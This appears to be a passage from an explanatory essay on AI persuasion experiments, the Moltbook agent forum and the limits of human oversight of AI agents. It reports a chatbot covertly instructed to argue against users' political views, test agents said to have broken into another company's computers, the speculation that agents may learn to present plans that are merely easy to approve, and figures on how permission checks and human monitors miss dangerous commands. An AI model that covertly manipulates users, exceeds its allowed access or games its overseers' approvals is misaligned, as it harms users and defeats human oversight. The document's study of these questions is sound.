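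In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won because it made so many arguments. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People who change their minds after hearing good arguments don't lose control, and may gain some. But participants were poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones did.

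Practising with the AI did little to improve the debaters' own skill. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what it would have said in their place, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. AI could still help its users reach more people. For example, a small charity that can't afford fundraisers could have a chatbot write to its supporters.

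Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

These participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics, which people seldom do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted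 naturally into the conversation.

The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the finer scale.

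Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt it. If a covert mention had worked as well as a full conversation, reaching about half the group should have produced an effect of about 0.18. The actual effect was a fifth of that, so the mentions were also weak. They were usually a few sentences in a conversation about something else.

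Mitelut and colleagues' simulation suggested that tiny nudges in one direction could add up over thousands of choices. Weekly surveys in this experiment showed no clear sign of that, but the average person in the covert group encountered the message only two or three times in eight weeks, so the results can't show what years of daily use might do. The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

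A company that tried this would also risk being noticed. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, even though it had been discreet. Arguing more often or more forcefully would probably change more opinions, but it would also be easier for users and outside auditors to detect. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if most voters used the same chatbot and it pushed them all the same way.

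## What happens when AI agents act and people watch

The chatbots in those experiments replied only when a person wrote to them. On Moltbook, an online forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026, AI agents write to one another. Under its rules, only agents can post, comment or vote, and people are "welcome to observe", so it looked like an early case of the second half of the prediction, in which machines act and people watch.

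### A forum for agents

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 429 posts on Moltbook at the start of its boom on 30 January and 44,411 by the end of the next day. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Elon Musk called Moltbook the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence.

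Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. The owner tells the agent to join Moltbook and writes files that set out its personality, beliefs and rules for posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency", since the agent follows a person's instructions but the person doesn't choose every post. But owners could also dictate a particular post, and people could post through an agent's account themselves. The security company Wiz found a flaw that let outsiders pose as any agent on the site. It also found only about 17,000 owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. One Wiz researcher said he had used his own agent to register a million of them.

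The strangeness of a post does little to show whether the agent or its owner thought of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that language models have learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI. An agent told only to post something may therefore write about machine consciousness, but an owner who wants attention may also ask it to.

### Telling a schedule from a person

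Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at when agents posted as well as what they wrote. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more under Moltbook's instructions. They read the forum, decide whether to post, and go dormant again. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of an account's gaps by their mean. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give 1.44. Li took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting on its own, and one above 1 as a sign that a person was involved.

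The data covered 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Li could classify the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times. By Li's measure, 15.3 per cent of these were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were under human influence, and the other 29.9 per cent fell in between.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had drawn attention outside the forum, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range. Li could not classify the first account to mention a secret language or the first to use "my human", a phrase suggested in Moltbook's instructions to agents.

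That last result is weaker than it seems. Only four of the six first posters had a usable ratio. Even if autonomous accounts were as likely as others to start a theme, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the four was autonomous ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$). The first account to mention a theme may also not be the one that made it popular.

A security breach gave Li a way to check the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February, when every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. The contrast is smaller if the comparison uses Li's main count of irregular accounts, 54.8 per cent. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the breach to 0.06 per cent afterwards, which is consistent with their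 depending on a few people who did not return.

Li's account of the restart is inconsistent. Li writes in one place that accounts run by people came back first, but elsewhere attributes a high share of autonomous accounts between 3 and 6 February to scheduled agents resuming before people did. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return may show mainly that the owner was paying attention.

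### What timing can miss

The 82 per cent of accounts that posted fewer than five times may differ from the rest, and Li had no set of accounts whose true status was known. The cut-offs also treat some independent agents as doubtful. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random share $p$ of those occasions. Its ratio is then

$$\sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent that posts half the time has a ratio of 0.71, which is in the middle range. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the time. A single interruption can raise the ratio further. If the owner's computer is off for two days, leaving nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 48, the ratio is 1.6, which Li would read as a sign of human influence.

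Human-controlled accounts can also be mistaken for autonomous ones, because a person can write a script that posts on a timer. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day. An agent that woke every four hours and posted once each time would make six, so at least half of these accounts followed some other schedule. A script can also produce many comments, which Li left out of the timing measure. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of each other. Li attributes this activity to human operators.

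*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that nobody can tell for certain whether an agent wrote a particular post unprompted, because a person could have privately instructed it to produce the same words at about the same time. Timing can still provide some evidence. If an agent responds to a news event faster than anyone could type an instruction, it probably acted alone, but most posts don't respond to an event with a known time.

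An agent's writing style can reveal which agent wrote a post, but not whether its owner told it what to write. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program matched texts to their authors 89.6 per cent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 per cent on Reddit.

### Spectators who were acting

Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) described a site where agents talk while their human creators "sit on the sidelines and watch". Later research does not fit that description well.

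*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June. It measured how much the meaning of each user's or agent's posts varied within a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and agents 0.49, and the agents' range narrowed further over their first weeks. A judge with a week of posts could probably tell many agents from people by this difference.

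Some agents stayed varied, and their owners seem to be partly why. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents that stood out from the others. About 94 per cent had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least once a week. Among owners of the more varied agents, the most recent change was more likely to be to the agent's tools, model settings or sources of information. One owner described himself as "watching and observing to see if something novel happens", but he had also talked to his agent at length about books that had influenced him. Because the survey invited only owners of distinctive agents and fewer than one in five replied, the average owner may do much less.

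The people Moltbook invited to observe were thus often acting through the agents they were watching. Their influence had limits, since an owner who adjusts an agent's settings doesn't choose what it writes days later. But outsiders could not see the owners' instructions, so the agents' apparent independence was poor evidence that people had lost control.

A group of AI agents can behave like a human crowd even when the individual agents don't seem human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that a few agents do most of the posting and that interest in a post fades with time, as in human forums, but that upvotes increased less with the length of a discussion than they do among people. The similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people, because many different processes produce such patterns and people produced some of the activity.

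### Why people make poor monitors

A foolish post on Moltbook does little harm, but an agent at work may delete a customer's records, so employers usually want somebody to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is difficult. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave a person to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But people's attention slips within about half an hour when they watch a display on which hardly anything happens. They also lose skills they rarely use, so when something unusual goes wrong, the operator has to take over with less practice than someone who did the job every day.

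*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent asks for permission so often that its user starts approving without reading. The user then follows the work less closely, gets less practice at it and becomes a worse judge of the next request. If developers also train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to present plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

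The evidence is stronger for the first part of this argument than for the rest. The experiments on cognitive surrender, for example, did not test whether people had permanently lost the ability to check an AI's answers. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a long series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

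Even a supervisor who never tires has limited time. If she spends four minutes checking each decision, she can check 120 in an eight-hour day. That covers everything an agent does if it makes 120 decisions a day, but only 10 per cent if it makes 1,200 and 1 per cent if it makes 12,000. To check all 12,000, she could spend only 2.4 seconds on each, so she could approve them all but wouldn't understand much of what she was approving.

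### How people supervise a programming agent

Some of the most detailed data on supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can request its user's permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for tasks. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

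Anthropic tested users' attention more directly. It hired 1,053 people to work with the agent and replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is broadly consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. Of the 116 that it missed, the human testers caught six. If both had reviewed every command, the share blocked would have risen only to 89.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with real files. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the check would still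 have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Many users had already stopped approving individual steps, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

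Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a less comfortable one, that the agent needs correcting midway more often when nobody checks each step.

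The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and it had no information about checks made outside the data. If the classifications are roughly right, people are less involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

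### People on call

Agents also ask people to do things they can't do themselves, such as looking at a dented car or tasting a meal. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes RentAHuman, a service through which agents book people for jobs such as photographing a school building or trying a new restaurant. Bhatt expects people to become "less in the loop and more on call". He argues that a doctor whom an agent asks only to check for a fever is supplying a measurement, without the authority the doctor would exercise in approving a treatment plan.

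This loss differs from the one in the prediction, because the person is busy while the agent decides what needs doing. People already work this way. Nurses take temperatures for doctors, and couriers deliver parcels without knowing what is in them. But an agent can easily make such requests of a great many people. One user's agent reportedly rang more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and whoever answered the phone did unpaid work for a stranger. The agent was still serving its user, so the time restaurant staff lost benefited another person.

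Bhatt proposes that agents record every request they make to a person, and that the law limit how many they can make in an hour. He also wants developers to remain liable when an agent asks someone to confirm a decision. Otherwise, a manager who clicks "yes" on an agent's choice of job candidate could face a discrimination claim alone. Most of his examples are imagined, and he gives no figures for how many people do this kind of work.

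### Keeping control without checking everything

People can control work without watching every step. The head of a hospital doesn't read each prescription, but she decides what the hospital is for, has auditors examine some of its records and can suspend a doctor. Anthropic similarly argues in its study of autonomy that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

A supervisor who checks a random 1 per cent of an agent's decisions can still detect a high error rate. A random sample of 120 decisions is nearly as informative about the error rate when the agent makes 12,000 decisions a day as when it makes 1,200, because precision depends mostly on the size of the sample. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is about 0.2 per cent. Sampling is less reliable for detecting rare errors. If one decision in a thousand is wrong,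 an agent that makes 12,000 decisions a day gets about twelve wrong, and on 89 per cent of days the sample contains none of them.

She can do better by checking irreversible decisions first. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 12,000 decisions would include 96 irreversible ones. She could check all of those and another 24 chosen at random. This depends on software that reliably identifies the irreversible actions. And if the agent made 120,000 decisions a day, 960 would be irreversible, eight times as many as she could check.

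Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep such a supervisor alert. An employer can limit what an agent may do without permission, have the supervisor review finished batches of related work, and give her regular breaks. It can also plant known errors in the agent's output to test her before a real error gets through. If she catches only three out of twenty, the employer learns that her approval is unreliable.

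*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to reverse an agent's actions may fail, particularly once the agent has done something irreversible. Someone also has to notice the problem in time. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

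An employer must also be able to manage without the agent it switches off. A haulage company that has dismissed its planners can stop its planning software, but its lorries will then stand idle. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, so that someone still knows how. This is slower and raises labour costs, so a rival that skips the practice can charge less. The competition that drives gradual disempowerment therefore also discourages companies from keeping the skills they would need after stopping an agent.
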